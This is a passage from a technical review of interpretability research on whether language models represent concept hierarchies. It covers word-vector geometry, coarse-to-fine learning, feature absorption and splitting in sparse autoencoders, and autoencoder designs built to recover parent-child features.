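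Several of the analysts' choices also favour a clean tree. Besides keeping one parent for each concept, Nava and Wyart matched each word to one meaning and dropped concepts without a clear match, which reduced 17,566 nouns to 11,735 word-concept pairs. They attached the children of each dropped concept to its nearest remaining ancestor. Requiring binary trees is even more selective. With seven-word trees, 144 roots qualify instead of 21, and most but not all of them beat the within-tree shuffle. Nava and Wyart sampled valid trees with equal probability rather than picking those that fitted best. But trees from one root share many words, so tests on 5,000 of them are far from independent.

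### What the explanation leaves open

The evidence supports the conclusion that this geometry needs no special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart go further, writing that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". To support that claim, they would have to show that the need to predict the next word had no effect on Gemma's vectors beyond that of the pair counts, but the theory does not cover how a transformer trains.

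A tree that originates in word counts can still reflect a real pattern the network has learned, rather than an artefact of the analysis. People write about birds and fish in similar contexts partly because both are animals, and a network trained on that text learns this similarity. Interventions are needed to test whether later computations use it.

Pairs such as "dog" and "leash" would test whether simple counts are enough to explain the hierarchy. The two words often occur together, so vectors based on counts should place them close together. They belong to distant parts of WordNet, though, so a pure taxonomy would place them far apart. If Gemma separated such pairs much better than the count-based vectors do, its representations would contain information about categories that the pair counts lack. The average curve cannot show this because it treats such pairs as noise.

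Word counts can also produce structures other than trees, depending on how the associations between words vary from pair to pair. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to words with several independent attributes, such as gender and number, and derives the parallelograms typical of crossed attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) treats continuous attributes and derives a circle for the months, whose associations follow the seasons.

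### Why networks can learn broad distinctions first

The eigenvalues above describe the vectors after training. An earlier paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), showed how closely related quantities set the order in which a network learns. The paper studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by two weight matrices in a row, with no operation in between. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to output the item's properties.

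A singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode links a contrast among items (say, animals against plants) to the properties that go with it, and its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the weights start out small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the learned strength of a mode at time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

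where a₀ is its initial strength and τ sets the speed of training. The curve stays flat, rises steeply and levels off at s. Starting from a small value ε, the mode comes within ε of its final strength after a time of about (τ/s) · ln(s/ε). For a network with a single weight matrix, the time is τ · ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s.

A worked example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). In suitable units, the singular values are √7, √3, 1 and 1. With ε = 0.001, the learning times in multiples of τ are as follows.

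| What the mode captures | Singular value | Two weight matrices | One weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the items have in common | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The deep network learns the broad distinction well before the narrow ones, while the shallow network learns everything at nearly the same time. Both can represent the same tables, so the order comes from how the deep network trains.

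The theory also predicts that the deep network will make temporary mistakes. No training example contains a flying salmon, but once the network has learned the first mode, its output for "the salmon flies" is a quarter of the value for a true property. The output rises to a half after the second mode, because one of the two animals flies, and returns to zero only after the third. Saxe and colleagues prove that the shallow network never makes such an error.

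However, the order of learning follows the singular values, so a network does not always learn the broadest categories in a hierarchy first. Saxe and colleagues show that if categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, contrast strongly enough with each other, that level has the larger singular values and the network learns it first. The same network also learned three flat categories hidden among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and data with cross-cutting structure. With two crossed attributes of unequal strength, it would learn the stronger one first, and a plot of its progress would look like a tree growing from the root.

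### The order of learning in language models

Language models learn from sequences of words rather than a table of items and properties. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) replaced the table with a matrix that records which words can follow which contexts. Under a squared-error loss and with freely trainable context vectors, learning time is again proportional to 1/s. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by a suitable plant. The model learned the division between animals and plants by epoch 20, and narrower properties such as living in water between epochs 40 and 200. The proof does not cover the loss that language models normally use, but this small experiment supports the prediction beyond the conditions of the proof.

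Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, built a three-level hierarchy into an artificial language. The last word of the language's core sequence comes from a category of 40 words, which divides into two halves of 20 and then into four groups of 10. The earlier words determine which group is allowed. In 100 tiny transformers, the average probability given to the whole category rose first, then the probability of the correct half, and then that of the correct group.

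Part of that order is guaranteed because the group lies inside the half and the half inside the category, so the probability of the category can never be the smallest of the three. How the model divides probability within the category is more informative. After 15,000 training steps, one model's 40 most probable words were the 40 words of the category, but the four groups were mixed together. Three of those groups had never followed that opening in training, so the model was making the errors that Saxe and colleagues predict, in which the wrong words still come from the right category. However, the word vectors had only four coordinates each, and that limit may itself favour broad distinctions.

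The best-known test on an ordinary language model is less conclusive than it looks. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared verbs at 450 saved stages of GPT-2 small's training by the words the model predicted after them, for example after "gave … to the" and "went … to the". Verbs of giving became distinguishable from verbs of motion about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ. For two other classes, both changes began at the same time. In a baseline built from word counts, differences between individual verbs appeared first, and Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards abstraction.

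Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, repeated the analysis on simulated learners that store each verb's statistics separately and share nothing between verbs. These learners have no representation of a class, yet some also showed class differences first. This happened because the test for classes requires only that distances between classes exceed distances within them, however small both are, while the test for individual verbs requires an average distance above 0.01. A learner that changes its estimates slowly therefore passes the class test before the verb test.

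The result therefore depends on how strongly single observations affect the learner. With weak smoothing, equivalent to 0.1 imaginary observations of every word in the vocabulary, individual differences came first in 98% of runs. With one imaginary observation of each word, class differences came first in 70% of runs. GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but the order in which these differences appear cannot establish that it does.

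A network can also learn a distinction early because it is easy to learn, even if it isn't at the top of a hierarchy. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searched saved training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B for directions that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Directions separating inconceivable events (chilling a drink using yesterday) from the others appeared first, and the direction separating improbable events (using snow) from impossible ones (using fire) appeared last. This order is coarse-to-fine, but the four kinds of event could just as well lie along a scale of plausibility.

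Other results point the opposite way. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to sample 100 features at each of several training stages. Early interpretable features mostly responded to particular tokens, and features for abstract concepts became common later. This need not contradict Saxe and colleagues, because a concept feature differs from a token feature in covering more word forms, and neither has to be a branch of a taxonomy. But it does show that whether models learn the abstract first depends heavily on what "abstract" means. In fully trained models, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found that lists of ten examples led more reliably to a middle-level category such as "fir" than to a broad one such as "plant", possibly because examples occur more often beside the middle-level name.

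Models learn hierarchies of parts and wholes in the reverse order, for a different reason. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on artificial grammars in which small units combine into larger ones. The models learned the rules level by level, starting with those closest to the visible tokens, and each higher level needed several times more data than the one below it. A real language contains both kinds of hierarchy, so a single curve of "coarse" against "fine" learning can mix two opposite trends. None of these studies runs a sharper test, which would compare when each WordNet split appears in a large model with how strong that split is in the model's training text.

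## Reading a hierarchy from a standard sparse autoencoder

The tests on word vectors all began with words that someone had already sorted into categories. An SAE needs no such list, which removes one way the analyst could influence a tree of its features. But nesting requires a broad feature and a narrow one to be active together, which the standard training objective penalises.

### A tree drawn across dictionaries

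Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same layer of a small language model. The smallest SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, one firing mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The largest had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

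To link features in different dictionaries, they took each pair and computed the cosine between the two features' activations on the tokens where one of them fired. They repeated this for the tokens where the other fired and kept the larger value. They drew a link if that value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold that kept the graph small enough to read.

This rule mostly detects whether one feature fires only on tokens where the other also fires. Suppose a broad feature has activation 1 on every base64 token and a narrow one has activation 1 on a random 1% of them. Wherever the narrow feature fires, both activations are 1, so the cosine is 1 and the rule links the features, even if those tokens have nothing else in common. The evidence for the real base64 features is stronger because they also differ in the next tokens they favour. For example, the digit feature favours further digits much less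 than the letter feature does.

The links did not form a tree either. Bricken and colleagues describe the structure as "more complex than a tree", because features at one level both split and merge to form those at the next. Even where the links branch neatly, they connect features from different dictionaries. Each SAE reconstructs the same activations on its own, and the largest SAE's reconstruction does not use the broad feature from the smallest. The drawing therefore shows how the description of the network changes as the analyst allows more features. Testing whether broad and narrow features exist side by side requires looking within a single dictionary.

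### Why the parent stops firing

For an input x with reconstruction x̂, a standard SAE minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where no activation f is negative and every decoder direction has length one. The constant λ sets the price of activation.

Suppose the network represents a dog by the vector g and a labrador by g + l, where g and l are perpendicular unit vectors. The SAE has one feature for dogs and one for labradors. It can reconstruct a labrador perfectly in any of the following ways, which differ in how much of g the labrador feature's decoder direction includes.

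| Labrador feature points along | Dog activation | Labrador activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| l + ½g | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| l + g | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last row has the lowest loss. In it, the dog feature still fires on poodles but no longer on labradors, which is feature absorption. The encoder can do this by measuring g − l, which gives 1 for a poodle represented by g and 0 for a labrador.

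*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that the loss falls steadily as the child takes over more of the parent's direction. In its calculation, the child's decoder direction can grow longer, so the sum falls from 2 to 1. With directions of fixed length, the sum falls less, as in the table, but the loss still falls at every step.

They also trained an SAE with four features on artificial data built from four perpendicular vectors. One vector was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the vectors occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer vectors occur only with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The feature for the common vector stopped firing whenever that rarer vector was present, and the rarer vector's feature pointed along the sum of the two. The SAE still recovered the other two vectors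 perfectly.

Absorption was partial when the data were less regular. When the strength of the parent vector varied, the parent's feature fired at only 0.22 on a typical input that contained both vectors, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. An activation coverage test would accept the parent on the first input and reject it on the second, although both contain it. Partial absorption also occurred without strict nesting. When the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

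### Missing first letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in a real model because it provides a hierarchy with known answers. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations, and compared the classifiers with features from published SAEs.

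In one SAE with about 16,000 features, a feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

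Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for answering S far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Gemma's activations therefore contained the information that this word starts with S, and the model used it, although the feature an analyst would have labelled "starts with S" did not activate.

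Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The absorption rate rose with the number of features and with sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports mean rates of up to about 0.35 for these tests. The measure counts a case only if every main feature for the letter is completely off and a single other feature clearly dominates, so it misses partial absorption. It stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has already moved the spelling information to the position of its answer.

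### Dorrell's condition

The dog example compares a few ways to code one pair. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. The analysis uses the loss above but lets each activation take the value that minimizes the loss, without requiring an encoder to compute it.

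Take a feature d, and let m_j be the average activation of another feature j over all inputs. Let θ_dj be the angle between their decoder directions. If the dictionary is optimal, there must be weights w(x) on the inputs where d is off, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every other feature j

Σ w(x) · f_j(x) / m_j = 1 − cos θ_dj.

In words, some weighted average of the inputs on which d is inactive must give every other feature an activation that matches its angle to d. Suppose d is "dog" and j is "labrador". If the labrador feature never fires while the dog feature is off, its average activation on those inputs is 0 whatever the weights. The cosine must then be 1, so the two features point in the same direction and are really one feature. So no optimal feature fires only when another feature is active.

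The condition comes from considering a small change to the code. Suppose that wherever the labrador feature fires, we lower the dog feature's activation by a small fraction ε of the labrador activation, and tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and the total activation falls on average by about ε(1 − cos θ)m, where θ is the angle between the two directions and m is the labrador feature's average activation. If the dog feature is on whenever the labrador feature fires, we can make this change, so the original code was not optimal.

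If the labrador feature sometimes fires alone, the same change would make the dog feature negative on those inputs. To avoid this, the SAE would have to raise the dog feature on all inputs by ε times the labrador feature's highest activation when it fires alone. If that activation exceeds (1 − cos θ)m, the two changes together would increase the training loss.

Splitting and absorption both remove the forbidden arrangement. Splitting replaces "dog" with separate features for labradors, poodles and other breeds, which fire one at a time. Absorption keeps a feature that looks like "dog" but fires only on dogs whose breed has no feature of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one narrow category is "none of the others".

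### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with ordinary web text. About 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of the 65,024 test tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition, and neither did any of the larger sets, of up to 100 features each, that Dorrell sampled.

This result rules out strict nesting among these features, but near-perfect nesting could still be common. A feature that is active on 0.5% of tokens, always at the same strength, has an average activation of 1/200 of that strength. The right side of the condition is never above 2, so a single token with the child on and the parent off is enough for the pair to pass Dorrell's test. If the child is on for 325 tokens and the parent is on for 324 of them, activation coverage is 99.7%. Most analysts would call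 these features parent and child, but the test would find no violation.

The same SAE did violate the condition on text unlike its training data. It had no violating pairs on English Wikipedia but had some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these pairs tended to be hierarchical. One parent feature normally fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so often that a feature for "as" and "like" never fires without it. In Python code, a feature for stray spaces became the parent of a feature that fires on islands and beaches in English prose, because both responded to indentation.

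A feature for beaches does not belong under a feature for stray spaces. When Dorrell checked the same pairs in web text, the children fired almost entirely while their parents were off, in one case for 2,115 of 2,129 activations. A feature that fires on nearly everything can therefore look like a perfect parent when an analyst measures coverage on unusual text. Checking each proposed pair again on text like the SAE's training data would expose these false parents.

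### Flat dictionaries and split features

A flat dictionary is poor evidence that the network has no hierarchy. In the dog example, the network's vectors nest perfectly, yet the best dictionary contains two features that never fire together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as replacing a broad feature's set of inputs with several nearly disjoint sets that together cover it. None of these sets is a parent of another, whether or not the network's own vectors nest.

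Splitting also occurs in data that have no hierarchy, so it does not show that a hierarchy exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and code a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. "Blue" has then split into blue square, blue circle and blue triangle, and "square" has split by colour in the same way, although neither attribute is nested within the other.

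The rule for drawing links can hide the crossing. If colour and shape contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length, the blue-square direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". If the colour vector is twice as long, the cosines become 0.89 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.7, only the links to the colours then remain, and the drawing is a tree with three colours at the top and three coloured shapes under each.

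Features that represent a continuous quantity can also split. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on points around a circle lowered their loss slightly by covering it with more features, each active on a smaller part. If an SAE may use only one feature for each point on a circle of radius one, the average squared error is 0.18 with four evenly spaced features and 0.05 with eight. The eight arcs can lie two inside each of the original four, which would look like a two-level tree. But the circle has no preferred boundaries, so the eight features can turn by half the width of a small arc without changing the error. Four of them then each straddle a boundary between two of the broad arcs.

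In Llama 3.1 8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs spread continuous concepts over many features, each of which responds to a limited region. An analyst who claims that a split reflects a hierarchy therefore needs evidence that the split's boundaries stay in place, for example after retraining the larger SAE from another random start.

### Whether splitting ends

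Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, features would eventually stop splitting, and the final ones could serve as the leaves of a tree. Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries gives a reason to doubt this for the standard loss.

Suppose an input activates two features with directions d₁ and d₂ and activations a and b. A new feature that points along ad₁ + bd₂ can reconstruct the same input alone. Its activation is the length of that sum, which is less than a + b unless the two directions coincide. As long as spare features are available, the loss therefore favours a new feature for every combination. In the limit, each input activates at most one feature. Inputs share a feature only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts from the decoder's constant vector, because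 such inputs differ only in strength. (Inputs within a distance λ/2 of the starting point need no feature at all.)

The number of rays may be small. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points that form a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. But different texts will rarely put a language model's activations on exactly the same ray, so the limit there is close to one feature for each input, which would make the dictionary a list of examples with no broad features. SAEs in use are far narrower, but the argument shows that nothing in the loss itself limits features to meaningful categories. Adding meaningless features can even lower the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes data on which 1,000 random features achieve a lower loss than the best two.

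Leask and colleagues tested SAEs of practical sizes. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be broken down further). On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that improved the reconstruction added something the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

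Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. When an SAE with 1,536 features was compared to one with 768, 657 of the larger SAE's features (about 43%) fell into this group, including one for the phrase "make sure", and so had no plausible parent in the smaller SAE. Some of the remaining features resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a feature for blue squares would resemble both a "blue" feature and a "square" feature.

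To test whether the features of large SAEs can be broken into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, combined directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given a list like this, a language model picked the matching original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

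The Einstein example is good evidence that a narrow feature can have several broader components, which a tree with one parent per item cannot represent. It is weaker evidence that the components are more basic, because the second SAE is itself trained to favor sparse combinations and explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

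### Evidence for stable features

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Larger SAEs had a similar number of broad features and more narrow ones, so splitting did not simply replace broad features with narrow ones.

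Peng and colleagues also found that a parent feature lost as the SAE grows can return at still larger sizes. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the cases with "ab" and 99% of those with "as". In the SAE with 2,048 features, those figures fell to 24% and 39%, and separate features for "ab" and "as" had appeared. In the largest SAEs, a feature for "a" as a whole was again easy to find.

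These SAEs limit how many features may be active on each input and have no penalty on activation strength. Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest, so the SAEs differed in this limit as well as in their number of features. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the parent was no longer lost. This suggests that the parent had stopped firing because other features filled the 32 available places, not because the dictionary was the wrong size.

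The same explanation fits one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial experiments, in which absorption appeared in an SAE without an activation penalty. The data contained 2.14 vectors per input on average, but the SAE could use only two features per input. Absorbing the parent into the child reduces the average number needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs were also under pressure to use few features, since the average number active rose only from 35 to 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Their tests are worth repeating with many more active features. However, a looser limit also has a drawback, because in Gemma, SAEs with many active features missed fewer words with a given first letter but fired more often on words starting with other letters.

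An SAE designed without a tree can still contain nested features if it has enough features. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from their largest SAE for one of the models, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Dorrell's condition does not rule out such pairs, because it depends on the activation penalty that these SAEs lack. But that SAE's 131,072 features form about 17 billion ordered pairs, so the count alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

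Nested activations also leave the angle between the parent's and child's decoder directions partly arbitrary. If a child fires only when its parent does, an SAE without an activation penalty can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's activation to compensate. Peng and colleagues show that this changes neither the reconstruction nor the inputs on which each feature fires. The angle therefore cannot show whether the network's own vector for hash browns is its vector for potatoes plus an independent part.

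## Checking parent-child links in autoencoders built to find them

Standard SAEs tend to absorb broad features into narrower ones, so several groups have changed the design to keep broad features active. Some of the new designs guarantee that a child feature is active only when its assigned parent is. In such an SAE, the parent of a "labrador" feature would have perfect activation coverage even if it responded to an unrelated topic such as tax law. Evidence for a hierarchy therefore has to come from properties the design does not guarantee, such as whether the parent is broader in meaning and whether one parent is enough.

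### What each design fixes in advance

*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary is made of nested parts. Each part, from the smallest to the full dictionary, must reconstruct the activations by itself. In the earlier example, the network represents a dog by g and a labrador by g + l. If the smallest part holds the dog feature but not the labrador feature, switching the dog feature off on labradors raises that part's squared error from 1 to 2. The standard loss has no such penalty. But the design doesn't link a narrow feature to any particular broad one, so an analyst has to look for the links afterwards.

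The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* fits each new feature to what the previous ones left over, but this doesn't keep the parent active. If the dictionary has a direction for the whole labrador, g + l, it fits the input better than the dog direction g does. The SAE picks g + l first, nothing is left over, and the dog feature stays off. Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs split and absorb features more than standard ones.

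In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, each feature in a top-level dictionary has its own small dictionary, which runs only when that parent feature is active and then contributes exactly one child feature. The output adds the child's vector to the parent's, following Park and colleagues. The architecture fixes the nesting, the addition and the number of children per parent.

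In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) learn the nesting from the data. Their HSAE consists of four SAEs, ranging from 2,048 to 16,384 features, that train together. Every 5,000 steps, each feature is reassigned to the parent with the most similar encoder vector in the next smaller SAE, except for the 20% of features with the weakest similarity, which get no parent. An extra loss term penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. Training also swaps one for the other at random 5% of the time.

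The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues combines nested reconstruction with a gate that switches children off when their parents are off. It assigns children according to how much capacity each parent needs, measured by the training loss accumulated on the inputs where that parent fires. It distributes the children so that each one's share of its parent's loss is as large as possible. If three parents had accumulated losses of 60, 30 and 10, they would get six, three and one of ten children. The method reassigns only children that have stopped firing. Because it assigns children by loss, a new link can join features unrelated in meaning, and parents that fire often tend to receive more children.

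All these explicit trees allow each node at most one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces AG-SAE, which allows up to three.

| Design | Fixed by the design | Left to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Small parts of the dictionary reconstruct the input alone | Whether any two features form a pair |
| Matching pursuit | Each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the chosen feature | Whether parent and child fire together |
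| Gated small dictionaries | Perfect nesting, two levels, one parent, equal families | What parents and children mean |
| HSAE | One parent for 80% of the features below the top level | How often the parent fires with the child, and what both mean |
| Tree SAE | Perfect nesting, at most one parent | What parents and children mean |
| AG-SAE | At most three parents, no loops, a minimum coverage | Which features have parents, and how many |

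HSAE doesn't force a parent to be active whenever its child is, so its coverage tests whether the features actually nest. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, parents were active on an average of 77% of their children's activations. When Luo and colleagues trained the four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards by the same rule, the figure was 66%. Both are far above chance, since about 50 features are active at a time and a random parent would be active on at most 2.4% of inputs on average. In Qwen3-4B, however, parents were active on only 35% of their children's activations, against 31% for separate training. Even with 77% coverage at each level, a feature at the fourth level would fire together with all three of its ancestors only 45% of the time if misses at different levels were independent.

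The shape of the HSAE tree is less informative. The dictionaries double in size from level to level and 80% of the features get a parent, so each potential parent has 1.6 children on average, whatever the network contains. Luo and colleagues suggest that concepts naturally branch in more than two ways, because a limit of two children made parents harder to predict from their children. But mismatches rose only from 21.3 to 22.8, a small difference on which to base a claim about how language models divide concepts.

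### When coverage misleads

Activation coverage is the fraction of inputs activating the child feature that also activate the parent. Cao and colleagues show that it can be 100% even when the two features are unrelated in meaning. One of their features fired on 20% of all test tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Its direction was close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. Most of the sparser features with a clear meaning fired only where this one did, so it counted as their parent by this measure.

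An unrelated child would have about 20% coverage with such a feature as its parent, so the perfect scores aren't a coincidence, but they are weak evidence. A simple correction is to divide coverage by the share of all inputs on which the parent fires. Perfect coverage is 5 times the chance level for a feature active on 20% of tokens and 200 times for one active on 0.5%. This correction wouldn't remove the "time" feature described earlier, a false parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the "time" feature isn't dense. It activates only weakly on the political words, so requiring a minimum activation strength would help more. Both false parents come from Tree SAEs, which shows that even a dictionary trained to contain a hierarchy needs a careful search.

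Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and take its weight vector d* as the direction of the child's concept. With all vectors scaled to length one, the score for a parent p and child c is

S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p),

where d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of child and parent. Both features must therefore help to build the child's concept. In the toy hierarchy, suppose d* points along bird = o + a + b, the parent feature along animal = o + a, and the child feature along b. The two dot products are 0.58 for the child and 0.82 for the parent, so the score is 0.58. A parent perpendicular to the bird vector would score 0. For ten supposed children of the dense feature, its direction matched the children's concepts poorly, ranking only within the top 20,000 of the SAE's 24,576 features.

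The score measures shared content but not which feature is broader. If parent and child are copies of each other and both point along d*, the score is 1, higher than for the genuine pair in the toy example. In Cao and colleagues' example of a feature that fires on "Monday", a feature for fragments such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the classifier better than the time feature did. The condition fails here without coverage, which rules out the fragment feature as a parent because it doesn't fire on every input where the "Monday" feature fires.

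To compare designs, they trained SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary. A proposed pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five closest to the classifier's direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or standard SAEs. But the links stored in the tree passed only slightly more often than pairs that a coverage-based search found in the same dictionary, so the advantage seems to come mainly from the features that training produces rather than from the recorded tree.

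The training also makes links more likely to pass this test. Cao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that nested reconstruction combined with the gate pushes a parent's direction towards its child's concept. In the one-parent, one-child case they analyse, the loss is lowest when the parent duplicates the child's concept and the child adds nothing. A parent with several different children can't match them all, which may keep parents broad in practice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some links in their trees still violate the condition.

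### Comparing the designs on images

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested only other groups' designs. They trained six kinds of SAE, with about 6,100 features each, on representations from image models, including CLIP, which learns from captioned images. The gated design supplies its own links. For the others, the researchers drew a link when the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's activations, giving strong activations more weight. This rule guarantees high coverage here too, so they looked for other signs of a hierarchy.

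One of their measures tests whether the child is narrower than the parent. It counts a link as correct if the images that activate the child are more alike than the images that activate the parent. Random links would count as correct half the time.

- In a standard SAE trained on CLIP, about a third of the features joined the graph, and most links ran from broad to narrow.
- Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries scored close to chance.
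- The gated design scored close to zero, so nearly all its children were less coherent than their parents.
- The matching-pursuit SAE had no links at all on CLIP, although it reconstructed the data best, with 6% of the variance unexplained against 11% for the standard SAE.

The result for the gated design is surprising, because each child fires only on images where its parent also fires. This could happen if a parent responds strongly to one kind of image and weakly to many others, and its children mostly divide up the weak responses. Grandien and colleagues trained this design on images. Its developers trained it on a language model and found plausible families, such as a "marriage" feature with children for "engagement" and "divorce". The image result shows that a hierarchy can be perfectly nested and still be meaningless, though it doesn't refute the language-model examples.

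A different Matryoshka design, which nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary, did better. Its 64 strongest activations must reconstruct the input, then its 128 strongest, and so on. On CLIP, 1,147 of its features were at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 in the standard SAE. Features differed clearly in breadth only between the top two levels, so the graph's depth overstates the number of distinct levels of abstraction.

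Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child grows stronger. This weakening appeared even in the gated design, and coverage can't detect it.

Their examples show how the training data can shape a hierarchy that passes such tests. One parent in CLIP covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because captions use the word "pool" for all of them. The network may really have this group, but its members share a name rather than being subtypes of one category.

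### Letting a feature have several parents

AG-SAE starts from four SAEs of the same sizes as HSAE's and searches for sets of parents. All the parents in a set must be active together on at least 40% of the child's activations. If z is a feature's activation and d its decoder direction, the support for a set P of parents of child c is

support(c, P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²,

where the sum runs over the parents in P and the averages over inputs where the child fires. Having no parent scores 0. A set must beat all its own subsets and every other candidate set of the same size by at least 0.001, and the child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The method then retrains the SAEs with a loss based on these criteria, searches for parents again, and repeats the cycle until the features and links change little.

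Shen and colleagues first tested this on artificial data built from 24 known directions and modeled on a benchmark called SynthSAEBench. Eight directions had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only when all its parents were.

| Method | Directions found (of 24) | Correct, no parent (of 8) | Correct, one parent (of 8) | Correct, two parents (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
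| Standard SAE | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

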